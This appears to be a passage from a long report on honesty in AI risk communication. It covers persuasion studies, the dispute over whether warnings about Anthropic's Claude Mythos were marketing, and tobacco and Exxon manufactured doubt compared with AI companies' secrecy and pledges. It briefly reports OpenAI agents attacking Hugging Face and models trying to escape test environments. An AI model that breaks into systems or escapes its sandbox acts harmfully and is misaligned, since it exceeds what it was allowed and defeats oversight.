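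Noah Wilson's smaller pilot study has similar weaknesses. He asked 100 people to read one of four short explanations of AI risk, and 79% then said they were more concerned. He had no control group, and 20 of his readers were friends and family. The differences between the explanations' effects were too small to rule out chance.

Speakers may gain little by making the danger sound closer. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes an experiment from March 2024 in which people read that job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. Those who read that it was imminent were not significantly more alarmed than those given a distant date, though people might respond differently to a date for extinction.

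### Persuasive and accurate messages

None of these studies measures whether a message gives people a more accurate view of AI. If the true risk is 90%, the Harvard talk moved its audience towards the truth, but if it is 10%, the talk moved them further away. The 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject before the talk raised their estimates by 12 points on average, and none lowered theirs. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. The newcomers may have had more to learn, or they may have been less able to spot weak arguments, and the group of experts is too small to help show which.

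A test that ranks messages has the same limitation. People who worry about losing their jobs may find a message about jobs compelling whether or not AI is likely to take theirs.

These studies also don't test Soares's main claim about substitute concerns, because the participants mostly read messages or headlines and didn't meet anyone who was hiding a larger fear. To test it, researchers could have people listen to a campaigner talk about chatbots and children, then tell a randomly chosen half that her main worry is extinction. They could compare how much each group trusted her and whether they still supported her proposals.

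### Choosing a message or hiding a motive

Trippenbach and colleagues openly hope that campaigns about jobs and children will also help prevent a catastrophe. They argue that public anger over chatbots linked to suicides could lead to safety testing before release, independent audits and liability for companies, and that these rules could later cover more powerful systems. They admit that governments might stop at shallow measures, such as age restrictions on chatbots.

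Like the health charity that talks to smokers about their children, a campaigner who follows this plan can choose a message because it appeals to parents without deceiving them, as long as she believes it. But parents may also need to know what else the campaigner wants. Suppose a mother donates because she wants age restrictions, while the campaign's leaders think these are shallow and plan to trade them away for audits of the most powerful models. If the leaders keep quiet so that she will go on thinking they share her priorities, they are deceiving her, even though everything in their advertisements is true. They could say on the donation page that they worry most about a catastrophe and that audits come first, but they are tempted to leave this out because some parents would give less.

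True stories can also give people a false idea of how common a harm is. Trippenbach and colleagues note that people judge how often something happens by how easily they can think of examples, so a widely reported suicide can make such deaths seem more common than they are. They recommend using vivid stories of present harms to draw attention to AI, however common those harms are, but they don't say they want people to overestimate the number of deaths. A campaigner who did want that would be using a true story to mislead the public. Any campaigner who tells such a story should say how often such deaths happen, or that nobody knows.

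## Do AI companies exaggerate danger to sell their products?

AI companies can profit from warning about their own models, because a model that could do great harm must also be very capable. Some critics conclude that the warnings are advertising. The best-documented case is Anthropic's warning about Claude Mythos, a model it announced in April 2026 and called too dangerous to release widely. Outside tests confirmed much of what Anthropic claimed about the model, and critics have little evidence that the company didn't believe its warning.

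### How a warning can sell

Lee Vinsel, a Virginia Tech professor who studies technology and society, coined the term "criti-hype" in 2021. Richard Seymour's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026) quotes his definition: "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* connects the term with the exaggerated claim that Meta's technology is amazingly good at making people buy things. Investors like that claim, so a critic who repeats it in alarm helps Meta.

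AI companies often warn about the dangers of AI themselves. Suppose one announces that its new model could help criminals hack into banks. Investors learn that the model is very good at programming. Banks learn that criminals may soon have something similar, which gives banks a reason to buy the model first and find their own weak points. Legislators may respond by requiring expensive safety audits, which the company can afford but a start-up can't.

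A warning of extinction gives customers a less direct reason to buy, but it still suggests that the product is powerful. Serazio (2026) jokes in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* that if AI can wipe out civilisation, it can surely handle some of your work emails.

Investors also have a reason to ignore the danger. If AI kills everyone, an investor who refused to buy the shares dies too, so she need only consider what they would be worth if people survive. A warning of extinction therefore need not lower a company's share price, as a carmaker's admission that its brakes might fail probably would. *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (Peck, 2026) reported before Anthropic's planned share sale that the possibility of an apocalypse was "surprisingly bullish". The warning could still cost investors money if legislators believed it and restricted the company.

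### From GPT-2 to the pause letter

In 2019 OpenAI said that its text generator GPT-2 was too dangerous for general release, and then released it in stages. Parmy Olson's Straits Times column *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* says that nothing happened except that people became more curious about what OpenAI was building. That outcome is good evidence that GPT-2 was less dangerous than OpenAI had feared, but we can infer little from it about what OpenAI believed beforehand, when it had little experience to go on.

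Critics made the same argument about the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause. New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* pointed out that Elon Musk, who signed the letter, kept his name in the press and strengthened his image as a futurist by predicting an AI apocalypse. But it allowed that he might believe his prediction.

Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, makes the more serious charge that AI executives talk about future catastrophe to divert attention from harms such as discrimination and deepfakes. He works for AlgorithmWatch, which monitors automated decision-making. In 2021, he says, the European Commission's documents on AI risk didn't mention the collapse of society. In September 2023 its president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated a warning of extinction signed by the heads of OpenAI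 and Anthropic. She then praised the voluntary rules that companies had drawn up in the United States, and a few months later pushed to weaken the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI.

The order of these events fits Kayser-Bril's theory, but he doesn't show that the warning changed von der Leyen's mind about the AI Act. She could have wanted weaker rules for other reasons, such as helping European companies compete.

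Swoboda and colleagues cite California as a counterexample, because its governor signed several bills on present harms such as deepfakes but vetoed SB 1047, the bill on catastrophic risk. They add that executives in other industries, including tobacco and energy, have usually played risks down, and that a company trying to avoid regulation would be taking a chance by frightening legislators. One co-author works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter, so he has an interest in the answer.

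Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion. The paper suggests that ChatGPT was the main reason, but an individual company could still raise more money after a frightening announcement.

### The dispute over Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April 2026. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) claimed that AI could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It said Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it.

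Anthropic gave the model to partners such as Apple and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, but not to the public. It also withheld the details of flaws that nobody had fixed yet. For many of these flaws, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document describing the flaw. Hackers can't work out the flaw from the code, but once Anthropic releases the document, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the company had written the document by April. Outsiders can therefore check later whether Anthropic was telling the truth, which they can't do with the evidence it redacted from METR's report.

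Project Glasswing was also a way to find customers. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $125 per million tokens of output.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accused Anthropic of using "fear-based marketing" to promote Mythos, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. But OpenAI was restricting access to similar tools of its own. In April it offered GPT-5.4-Cyber only to users who passed its strictest checks (Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026)), and in May it limited GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted defenders of critical infrastructure (Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026)).

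Altman wasn't necessarily being inconsistent. OpenAI gave the public a version of GPT-5.5 with strict safeguards, while Anthropic kept Mythos from the public. He could also object to Anthropic's language and still agree that hackers shouldn't have such tools. But in 2023 he had said of his own industry's technology, "We face existential risk," and as a competitor he had a reason to belittle Mythos.

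The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests of Mythos. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, in which it had to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could do any of these tasks before April 2025. AISI also built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture, and estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours to capture it. Mythos captured the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done.

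AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access. AISI couldn't say whether the model could break into well-defended ones, because the simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Mythos also failed to complete a second simulation.

A month later, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos, which captured the first network in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement on the first network precisely, because a model with a true success rate of 50% would succeed three or fewer times in about 17% of such tests.

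Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that Anthropic gave its partners the newer version of Mythos in April. AISI's first results therefore understated what those partners could do, and people who compared the early version with GPT-5.5 understandably saw little difference.

Epoch, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen tests of hacking ability, most of which measure how well a model can exploit a flaw it already knows about. On this combined measure, Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend, though it could be anywhere from three to thirteen months ahead. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

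Epoch found much weaker evidence of a leap in finding flaws. Twenty-one organisations recorded serious flaws at a rate 142% above their 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was paying for a lot of extra searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, a heavily audited piece of software, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that it found problems better than the tools the project had used before.

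Anthropic was right that Mythos was much better than earlier models at exploiting flaws, but it may have exaggerated how much better Mythos was at finding them. The thousands of flaws Mythos found made an impressive headline, but they were poor evidence of a large improvement over earlier models.

Anthropic also seems to have overestimated its lead. It expected another company to take six to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking ability, but OpenAI came close within weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Epoch's later comparison, which put Mythos well ahead at exploiting flaws, makes the estimate look less mistaken. A company that wanted to impress investors would make this error, but so would an honest company that knew less about its rivals' work than its own.

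In June Anthropic released a Mythos-class model called Fable 5 to the public. It blocked risky requests in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and passed most of them to a weaker model. Anthropic's product head told Fortune that the company was now more confident in its safeguards (*Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public*, 2026). Anthropic had said in April that it hoped to offer models of this kind widely once it had better safeguards, so the release didn't contradict its earlier position, even though the two-month delay can look like a repeat of GPT-2.

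### Profitable, insincere and false

In September 2026 the argument about marketing shifted from hacking to extinction. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Evan Hubinger, who leads some of its AI safety work, wrote that the company really did believe AI could kill everyone. He put the chance at more than 10% within ten years. Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time.

Critics often treat a warning's profitability as evidence that it is insincere, or its insincerity as evidence that it is false. A company that makes smoke alarms profits from warning people about house fires, but it can believe the warning, and house fires are real. An executive who thinks his model is harmless but calls it dangerous to attract investors is lying, but what he says may still be true. OpenAI could have been sincere in its warnings about GPT-2 and still been wrong.

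The critics disagree about whether the warnings are sincere. Serazio says the warnings are part of a sales pitch, "intentional or not". Seymour doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say. He thinks their belief in the danger also helps them justify their work, because they can tell themselves that worse people will build the technology if careful people don't. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, is more suspicious of the companies' motives, and argues that stories of rogue AI impress investors and that the environmental damage the companies do is the greater threat.

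Kayser-Bril accuses the executives of duplicity because some of them called for a moratorium in 2023 and then kept building. This may have been hypocrisy, but an executive can want every company to stop and still refuse to stop alone. Kayser-Bril thinks the executives more likely noticed how well the story worked than planned it in secret. An internal message in which they called Mythos ordinary while planning to frighten people with it would be stronger evidence of insincerity.

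Seymour also argues that the warnings are false. He says that a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, has no more internal goals than a thermostat. In his view, researchers who talk about its goals are only describing its behaviour, and they are wrong to treat those goals as causes that could lead it to scheme against people. But a thermostat heats a room without wanting anything, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so whether or not they had goals in Seymour's sense. His argument is a better reason to doubt particular stories about scheming machines than to conclude that AI can't be dangerous.

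Profit does make a warning weaker evidence of danger. Suppose that 30% of new models are dangerous, and that companies warn about 90% of those. If warnings cost them sales, they might also warn about 10% of the harmless models by mistake. A warning would then raise the chance that a model is dangerous to

0.27 ÷ (0.27 + 0.07) = 79%.

If warnings bring in money and companies issue them about 60% of harmless models, the chance rises only to

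0.27 ÷ (0.27 + 0.42) = 39%.

A listener who knows that warnings are profitable should trust them much less, but that gives her no reason to think the model is safer than she previously thought. She can learn far more from a test by someone who isn't selling the model.

### Evidence against the marketing theory

If AI companies warned of danger mainly to make sales, we would expect outside testers to usually find less danger than the companies claim, and people with nothing to sell to be less worried than the companies' employees. We would also expect the companies to avoid delays that cost them more than the publicity is worth, and to stop warning if the public turned against them.

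The strongest evidence against the theory in the case of Mythos comes from AISI, a government body with no model to sell, whose tests found that Mythos could do much of what Anthropic said it could. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, also thought the risks were credible and the restricted release was reasonable. But nobody has a test for Hubinger's 10% comparable to AISI's tests of whether a model can take over a network.

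Delays are harder to interpret because they give rivals time to catch up, but announcing one also publicizes how powerful the model is. In August OpenAI delayed its next model, Astra, after it showed critical hacking abilities in safety tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). The longer a company forgoes sales, the less plausible it is that the company wanted only the publicity. If critics count every release and every delay as marketing, their theory can't be tested.

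Public hostility to AI suggests the warnings aren't winning over ordinary customers. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* says politicians used the September warnings to call for hearings and pauses, which could hurt Anthropic's and OpenAI's share sales. It concludes that if the warnings were marketing, they were "a massive failure". Companies sometimes run bad campaigns, though, and Peck found investors untroubled. But when AI companies pay for advertising, they seem to choose a very different message. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency, with AI organising book clubs and writing children's fan letters.

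Some of the frightening news also makes the companies look incompetent, which a company trying to seem powerful would presumably want to avoid. 凤凰网's *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026) reports, in Chinese, on a discussion among TechCrunch editors. Kirsten Korosec thought that reports of models breaking their limits could amount to showing off, even if nobody planned it that way. Sean O'Kane replied that incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face didn't look like polished publicity, because they suggested that companies couldn't control their own models.

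Coxon gave up his job, and Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers of AI. Big Technology notes that people who speak out against AI companies can find book deals and new jobs, so Coxon may have lost less than he seems to have. Hinton, a Nobel laureate, has less need of a book deal or a new job.

Even people who have left the industry may overrate what they helped to build. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* argues that technology companies have encouraged, and come to believe, a myth of brilliant men whose inventions most people cannot understand. On this view, an AI researcher may find the danger easier to believe in because it makes his work seem more important, and so could exaggerate it for years without lying or selling anything.

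## Do AI companies play danger down, as tobacco and oil companies did?

Critics also make the opposite accusation, that AI companies know their products are more dangerous than they admit. Internal documents obtained by courts and journalists show that cigarette makers and Exxon did this. AI companies have lobbied against regulation, discouraged former employees from speaking and withdrawn a safety promise. But nobody has yet published evidence that an AI company found a danger to be real and then told the public it wasn't.

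### How cigarette makers manufactured doubt

In December 1953 the heads of nearly all the big American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. According to PBS's *A Council of War*, two studies linking smoking to lung cancer had made them fear for their industry. They hired a public relations firm, Hill & Knowlton, and asked for a campaign that was "entirely 'pro cigarette'". In a memo later that month, the writer described the link with cancer as "a serious problem of public relations" and regretted that nothing could "stop people from being interested in their health".

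The executives also agreed not to compete by hinting that one company's cigarettes were less risky than another's. A company that advertised a safer cigarette would have suggested that the others were dangerous. The account of this agreement, and much of what follows, comes from the US Department of Justice's brief *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States*, which summarises what a federal court found after the government sued the companies for fraud.

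On 4 January 1954, tobacco companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as a full-page advertisement in 448 newspapers. They argued that lung cancer had many possible causes, that the authorities disagreed about which was to blame, and that there was "no proof" that cigarettes were one of them. They said the statistics could apply equally well to other aspects of modern life. "We believe the products we make are not injurious to health," they wrote, in the text reproduced by PBS. They also promised to pay for research by independent scientists.

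By 1954 the companies had already recorded many known carcinogens in cigarette smoke. Someone who knew this could still sincerely have thought the case against smoking unproven, but that excuse became weaker every year. The court found that the companies came to understand the harm better than the public or the health authorities did, but they went on calling it an open question for more than forty years.

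John Hill, who ran the public relations firm, then persuaded the executives that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*. By funding studies, they could prolong the controversy. Company lawyers directed some of these research programmes and aimed them at favourable results. The companies cited the conclusions as independent without disclosing that they had paid for the research. They set up one indoor air research centre in a way meant to hide their involvement. In an internal document, British American Tobacco described the aim of a joint industry committee as "defensive research aimed at throwing up a smoke screen".

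A company can call for more research indefinitely, because every study leaves some question open, and people keep smoking in the meantime. A senior Philip Morris executive later explained that the strategy gave smokers "a psychological crutch and a self-rationale to continue smoking".

The most famous description of the method comes from a 1969 marketing document at another cigarette company, Brown & Williamson. "Doubt is our product," its unidentified authors wrote, because doubt was the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind. SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* also quotes the objectives filed with the document, the first of which was to remove the "false conviction" that smoking causes lung cancer. So the marketing staff may have believed that cigarettes were safe, or may have kept up the pretence even among themselves. The document proves that they planned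 to create a controversy, but not that they knew smoking was dangerous.

Other documents did show that the companies' leaders knew. In 2006, after a nine-month trial with nearly 14,000 exhibits, a judge found that the companies had deceived the public for over fifty years. They appealed on points of law but didn't challenge any of the findings of fact, though their lawyer said they disagreed with them. The appeals court upheld the ruling in 2009 and said it was "not dealing with accidental falsehoods, or sincere attempts to persuade".

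### What Exxon predicted and what it told the public

Exxon's case is easier to measure because its scientists made numerical predictions. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) collected all 16 known projections of global temperature that the company's scientists reported between 1977 and 2003, and compared them with the warming that followed.

Ten of the 16 projections (63%) matched the observed rise in temperature. Some of the 16 were high and low versions of the same forecast, and if each graph or table counts only once, ten out of 12 (83%) matched. Supran and colleagues also calculated skill scores, which compare a projection's errors with those of a forecast of no warming. A perfect projection scores 100%, and one no better than the forecast of no warming scores zero.

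| | Exxon and ExxonMobil, 1977–2003 | Academic and government scientists, 1970–2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Average projected warming per decade | 0.20 ± 0.04°C | 0.19 ± 0.03°C |
| Average skill score | 67% | 69% |
| Uncertainty in the average projection | ±21% | ±16% |

The company therefore knew about as much as anyone else. Its scientists were uncertain, but their range of estimates ruled out the possibility that burning fossil fuels would cause no warming. They also predicted that human-caused warming would be detectable by 2000, give or take five years. In 1995, the IPCC announced that it had detected a human effect on the climate.

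In public, Exxon stressed uncertainty. An internal memo from 1988 proposed to "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect. In 1999 the chief executive, Lee Raymond, said that projections rested on "completely unproven climate models, or, more often, sheer speculation". His successor, Rex Tillerson, said in 2015 that the models weren't good enough for anyone to really know how the climate would differ between 450 and 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide. Exxon's own 1982 projection implied a difference of 1.3°C.

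ExxonMobil claims that critics have falsely accused it. In the Potsdam Institute's *New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew* (2023), Supran called the study's results "the nail-in-the-coffin" of that claim. He and Oreskes have given expert advice in some of the lawsuits against oil companies, so they have an interest in the dispute. But other researchers can check the company's old graphs against the temperature record.

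It is harder to tell whether the executives knew what their scientists had found. An Exxon scientist briefed the company's management committee on the greenhouse effect in 1977, and the 1982 projection circulated widely among managers. But Tillerson, speaking 33 years later, may never have seen it. In the tobacco case, the appeals court doubted that one can prove a company's intent to deceive by combining what different employees knew. It upheld the verdict because the executives who made or approved the false statements must have known they were false.

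### Three tests of manufactured doubt

*The science of spin* defines manufactured doubt as deliberately misrepresenting "knowable facts" to promote an agenda. The tobacco and Exxon cases suggest three questions to ask of any company accused of it:

- Private knowledge: did the people who spoke for the company have good evidence of the danger, and believe it?
- Public denial: did they tell the public that the danger was absent, or much more doubtful than they thought?
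- Organised concealment: did the company arrange things so that outsiders wouldn't find out?

The cigarette makers meet all three tests. Exxon clearly meets the first two, though there is doubt about what each executive had read. It fits the test of concealment less well, because its scientists published some of their projections in academic journals. The company still misled the public, because far more people heard Raymond on television or read its advertisements than read the journals.

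All three tests matter, because each fault can occur without the others. A company can deny a danger it has never looked for, which may be reckless but isn't lying. It can also know of a danger and say nothing about it, without denying it or hiding the evidence.

### What an AI company could know

The test of private knowledge is harder to apply to AI companies than to tobacco companies. By the time of the Plaza meeting, researchers had published evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, and the tobacco companies could check it in their own laboratories. Nobody has a comparable finding that AI will cause a catastrophe, and experts' estimates of the risk differ too widely to say that AI companies know the true figure and are hiding it.

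An executive can still hide his own opinion. If he privately thinks the risk is 10% and tells a legislator it is negligible, he is lying about what he believes, just as the researcher is when she says 50%. Jacob Coxon accused executives of something like this when he left Anthropic, but the only evidence he gave was his recollection of conversations.

Companies also know much about their own models that outsiders don't, such as how often a model tried to escape its test environment, whether it helped testers design a weapon, and which safety checks the staff skipped. These are knowable facts in the sense of the definition. If a company's tests showed that a model gives useful help with making a virus more infectious, and the company told a regulator that it had found no such ability, this would closely resemble the tobacco case, whatever the chance of human extinction.

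"More research is needed" is also a much better argument about AI than it was about cigarettes, because it is often true. One way to tell whether a company means it is to ask what result would change its mind, and whether it gives outsiders the access they need to look for that result. After forty years, the cigarette makers' research council still hadn't found any proof that smoking causes disease. Technology companies do sometimes use the tobacco companies' argument. Kayser-Bril notes that in a March 2026 trial, experts for Meta and YouTube said the evidence was too weak to blame the companies' products for addiction.

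### What technology executives have said

Kayser-Bril thinks AI companies have reversed the tobacco strategy by talking about future dangers to distract from present ones. He points out that even the nuclear industry, which really could cause catastrophes, always played them down. If he is right, a company could exaggerate one danger while hiding another.

But executives don't all talk about the danger the same way. In late 2024 The Obsolete Newsletter, a freelance journalist's publication on AI and capitalism, compared what the heads of the largest technology companies had said about extinction. Leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all said that AI could cause it. Among the heads of the largest firms, only Elon Musk had said so explicitly. Microsoft's Satya Nadella said he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of AGI. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips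 AI companies use, compared the technology to a microwave oven. Amazon's Andy Jassy wrote to shareholders about the benefits without mentioning extinction.

These men had a motive to reassure people. According to a book that the newsletter cites, Mark Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm, so in 2014 he invited Musk to meet him to ask him to tone down his warnings. But there is no sign that Zuckerberg was hiding a fear of AI. Two years later he publicly called worries about an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, which fits what he seems to have told Musk in private.

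Yann LeCun, who thinks the risk is tiny, was one of the researchers Zuckerberg brought to that meeting. Working for Facebook gave him a reason to play down the danger, but he seems to believe what he says. He has argued his case in public for years against some of the most respected people in his field, and nobody has produced a private message in which he sounds more worried. If he is wrong, he is making an honest mistake, which a tobacco scientist who had read his employer's research on carcinogens could not claim.

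In February 2015 Sam Altman called superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In November 2023 he said he didn't think everyone would go extinct, and in a long essay in September 2024 the only drawback he specified was disruption to jobs. The newsletter suggests that investors, lawyers and the prospect of regulation made executives more cautious about what they said, though it allows that their views may have changed as they watched the technology develop. Altman's statements don't strictly contradict each other, since the greatest threat to humanity could still be unlikely to kill everyone, but the later essay gives no hint that he had ever been afraid.

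Journalists can soften a warning too. In 2023 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told *60 Minutes* that the downside of AI was that humanity might lose control of it. The programme's narrator then said this meant losing control over disinformation and fake images.

### What large companies disclose

If businesses in general were playing down AI risk, their official documents might show it. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) looked for any mention of 24 kinds of AI risk in the annual reports and AI policies of the world's 100 largest listed companies and of another 100 chosen at random from the next 900. Of the largest 100, 32% acknowledged none of these risks. The researchers estimate that 62% of the largest 1,000 acknowledged none, with the true share probably between 54% and 70%.

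This is weak evidence of concealment. Most of these companies don't build general-purpose AI, and the managers of some, such as Nestlé and Saudi Aramco, may never have formed a view about its dangers. A company may also manage a risk that it doesn't mention. Of the largest 100, 71 described some safety measure but only 68 acknowledged a risk, so at least three reported precautions without naming any of the dangers on the list. Saeri and colleagues call disclosure an imperfect proxy for what a company recognises, since a company can also mention a risk for show.

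The 13 companies in the top 100 that build general-purpose AI should know more than the rest, so their omissions are more suspicious. Eleven of them acknowledged that AI might discriminate against people, but only two acknowledged misalignment, in which an AI system acts against the goals of the people who made it or use it. None of the 100 companies mentioned the danger that competition would push developers to release unsafe systems, although the experts the researchers surveyed judged this one of the most severe risks.

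These developers may have kept quiet about misalignment because they expected a frightening statement to hurt their share price, or because they didn't believe it was a serious problem. The reports may also discuss bias because the lawyers who draft them are familiar with discrimination. The researchers gathered most of the documents in January and February 2026, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so the next reports will be more revealing. If a company's agents have broken into another firm and its annual report still discusses only bias, it will be hard to believe that the company hadn't thought of other risks.

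The sample leaves out some of the most important developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, because the researchers chose only companies with publicly traded shares, which these two did not have at the time. Both publish system cards, documents that describe how they tested a new model and what dangerous things it could do, whereas no cigarette maker published its own tests for carcinogens with each new brand. Anthropic's warnings about Mythos went much further than a company trying to play down the danger would have gone. OpenAI also published a technical report on the Hugging Face attack, though it could hardly have kept the attack secret, since Hugging Face had already announced it.

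But Exxon's journal articles show that publishing the facts isn't always enough. A company can describe a dangerous ability in a 200-page document that only specialists read, while its chief executive tells a television audience there is nothing to worry about. To judge whether a company is honest, one has to compare its system cards with what it says to customers and legislators.

### Money spent against regulation

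Cigarette makers gave their trade group, the Tobacco Institute, more than $600 million over four decades. AI companies and their investors have begun to spend on a similar scale. In August 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political group with over $100 million to support candidates who oppose strict AI laws. Google, OpenAI and Meta had already lobbied against California's SB 1047.

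Political spending isn't deceptive in itself. An executive who sincerely thinks a bill will do more harm than good may pay to defeat it, just as its supporters pay to get it passed. The newsletter's author thinks few of the companies' arguments against SB 1047 stand up to scrutiny, but people can sincerely believe bad arguments. The spending would resemble the Tobacco Institute's if the companies used it to spread claims they knew were false, or to secretly pay experts who seemed independent.

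AI companies also disagree with each other, which the cigarette makers took care to avoid. Tobacco executives warned one another that if one or two companies broke ranks, especially in their advertising, "obvious vulnerability would be the result". In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. An AI company that knew of a danger common to all models would struggle to keep the others quiet, because Anthropic sells its products partly on their safety and its rivals are eager to call its warnings marketing.

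### Silenced staff and private plans

The closest parallel to the tobacco companies' secrecy is a set of agreements that OpenAI used until 2024. In May of that year, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or reveal that they had made the promise. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, refused to sign.

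Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he hadn't known about the threat to people's shares, and that OpenAI had never carried it out. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI this power, though his signature doesn't prove that he noticed those passages. A day later, OpenAI told former employees it was releasing them from the agreements.

These agreements meet the test of organised concealment, because OpenAI hid both the criticism and the fact that it was hiding it. They aren't evidence that OpenAI had a danger to hide, since a company might also want to stop former staff from complaining about pay or office politics. But the agreements did make OpenAI look safer than it otherwise would have, because outsiders couldn't tell how many former employees were silent because they had no complaints.

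They also weaken an argument in the companies' favour, that someone would have leaked the proof if the companies were hiding a known danger. Suppose we think there is a 30% chance that an AI company is running a campaign like the cigarette makers', and that such a campaign would have a 60% chance of coming to light within a few years. If nothing comes to light, the chance that there is a campaign falls to

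(0.3 × 0.4) ÷ (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7) = 15%.

If secrecy agreements cut the chance of discovery to 20%, it falls only to 26%. These numbers are invented, but discovery can take decades. Journalists uncovered Exxon's papers in 2015, 38 years after the first briefing to its management committee.

One private document from an AI company is already public, an email that OpenAI published in 2024 during a legal dispute with Musk. OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, sent it to Musk, Altman and Brockman in January 2016, a few weeks after the company was founded. He wrote that "it will make sense to start being less open" as they got closer to building AI. He said the word "open" in the company's name meant that everyone should benefit from AI, and that it was fine not to share the science. He also thought sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being, because it helped with recruitment.

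The email shows a private plan that differed from OpenAI's public image. At its launch, OpenAI had said it would encourage its researchers to publish their work, and people who took jobs there because of this might have chosen differently if they had known what Sutskever expected. But he was answering an article about the risk that an unscrupulous person would use openly shared research to build unsafe AI, and he took that risk seriously rather than denying it. The founders could have avoided misleading anyone by saying at the start that they would share less as the technology became more dangerous.

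OpenAI was also late in telling Australia about a breach of the country's Medicare portal in June 2026. Whatever the reason, a late warning leaves officials uninformed when they most need to act. To show that the delay was also deceptive, one would need to know when OpenAI's managers learned of the breach and what they did before reporting it. They might have been checking the facts or hoping the breach would go unnoticed in Australia.

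### Anthropic's dropped pledge

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause developing more powerful models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. It withdrew that promise in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the new version, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over a competitor.

A promise is a lie only if the person making it doesn't intend to keep it, so someone who sincerely makes a promise and later changes her mind may let people down, but she hasn't lied. Anthropic's leaders could have meant what they said in 2023 and then concluded, as the race became closer, that stopping alone would only put less careful companies in front. Anthropic announced the change, which the cigarette makers never did when their beliefs about smoking changed.

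A sincere promise can become misleading before the company withdraws it. Suppose managers privately decide in October to drop a pledge, and in December one of them tells a legislator, "Our policy commits us to pause." The statement is true because the old policy is still in force, but the manager is paltering (using a true statement to mislead), because he wants the legislator to rely on a commitment he knows will soon end. Nobody has shown that this happened at Anthropic. Evidence would have to come from the company's records of when it decided and what its staff told people afterwards.

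The wording of the original pledge could also have misled people if the people who wrote it already doubted that they would stop while rivals carried on. They should then have promised to pause "unless a competitor is close behind", which would have impressed far fewer people. A message from 2023 in which they admitted such doubts would be strong evidence against them. Without one, the fairest conclusion is that they promised more than they could deliver. Even if everyone who made the pledge was sincere, employees who joined Anthropic because of it and legislators who thought it made a law less urgent still have reason to feel wronged.

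## What may governments hide about a catastrophic technology?

OpenAI could threaten to take away former employees' shares to keep them quiet, but a government can imprison people who reveal its secrets. Few people object when it uses this power to hide instructions for building a bomb. It is much harder to defend a government that hides from citizens the danger they face from its bombs or reactors. A government may also hide what it has promised an enemy. One such deception, in 1962, may have helped prevent a nuclear war.

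### How to build a bomb

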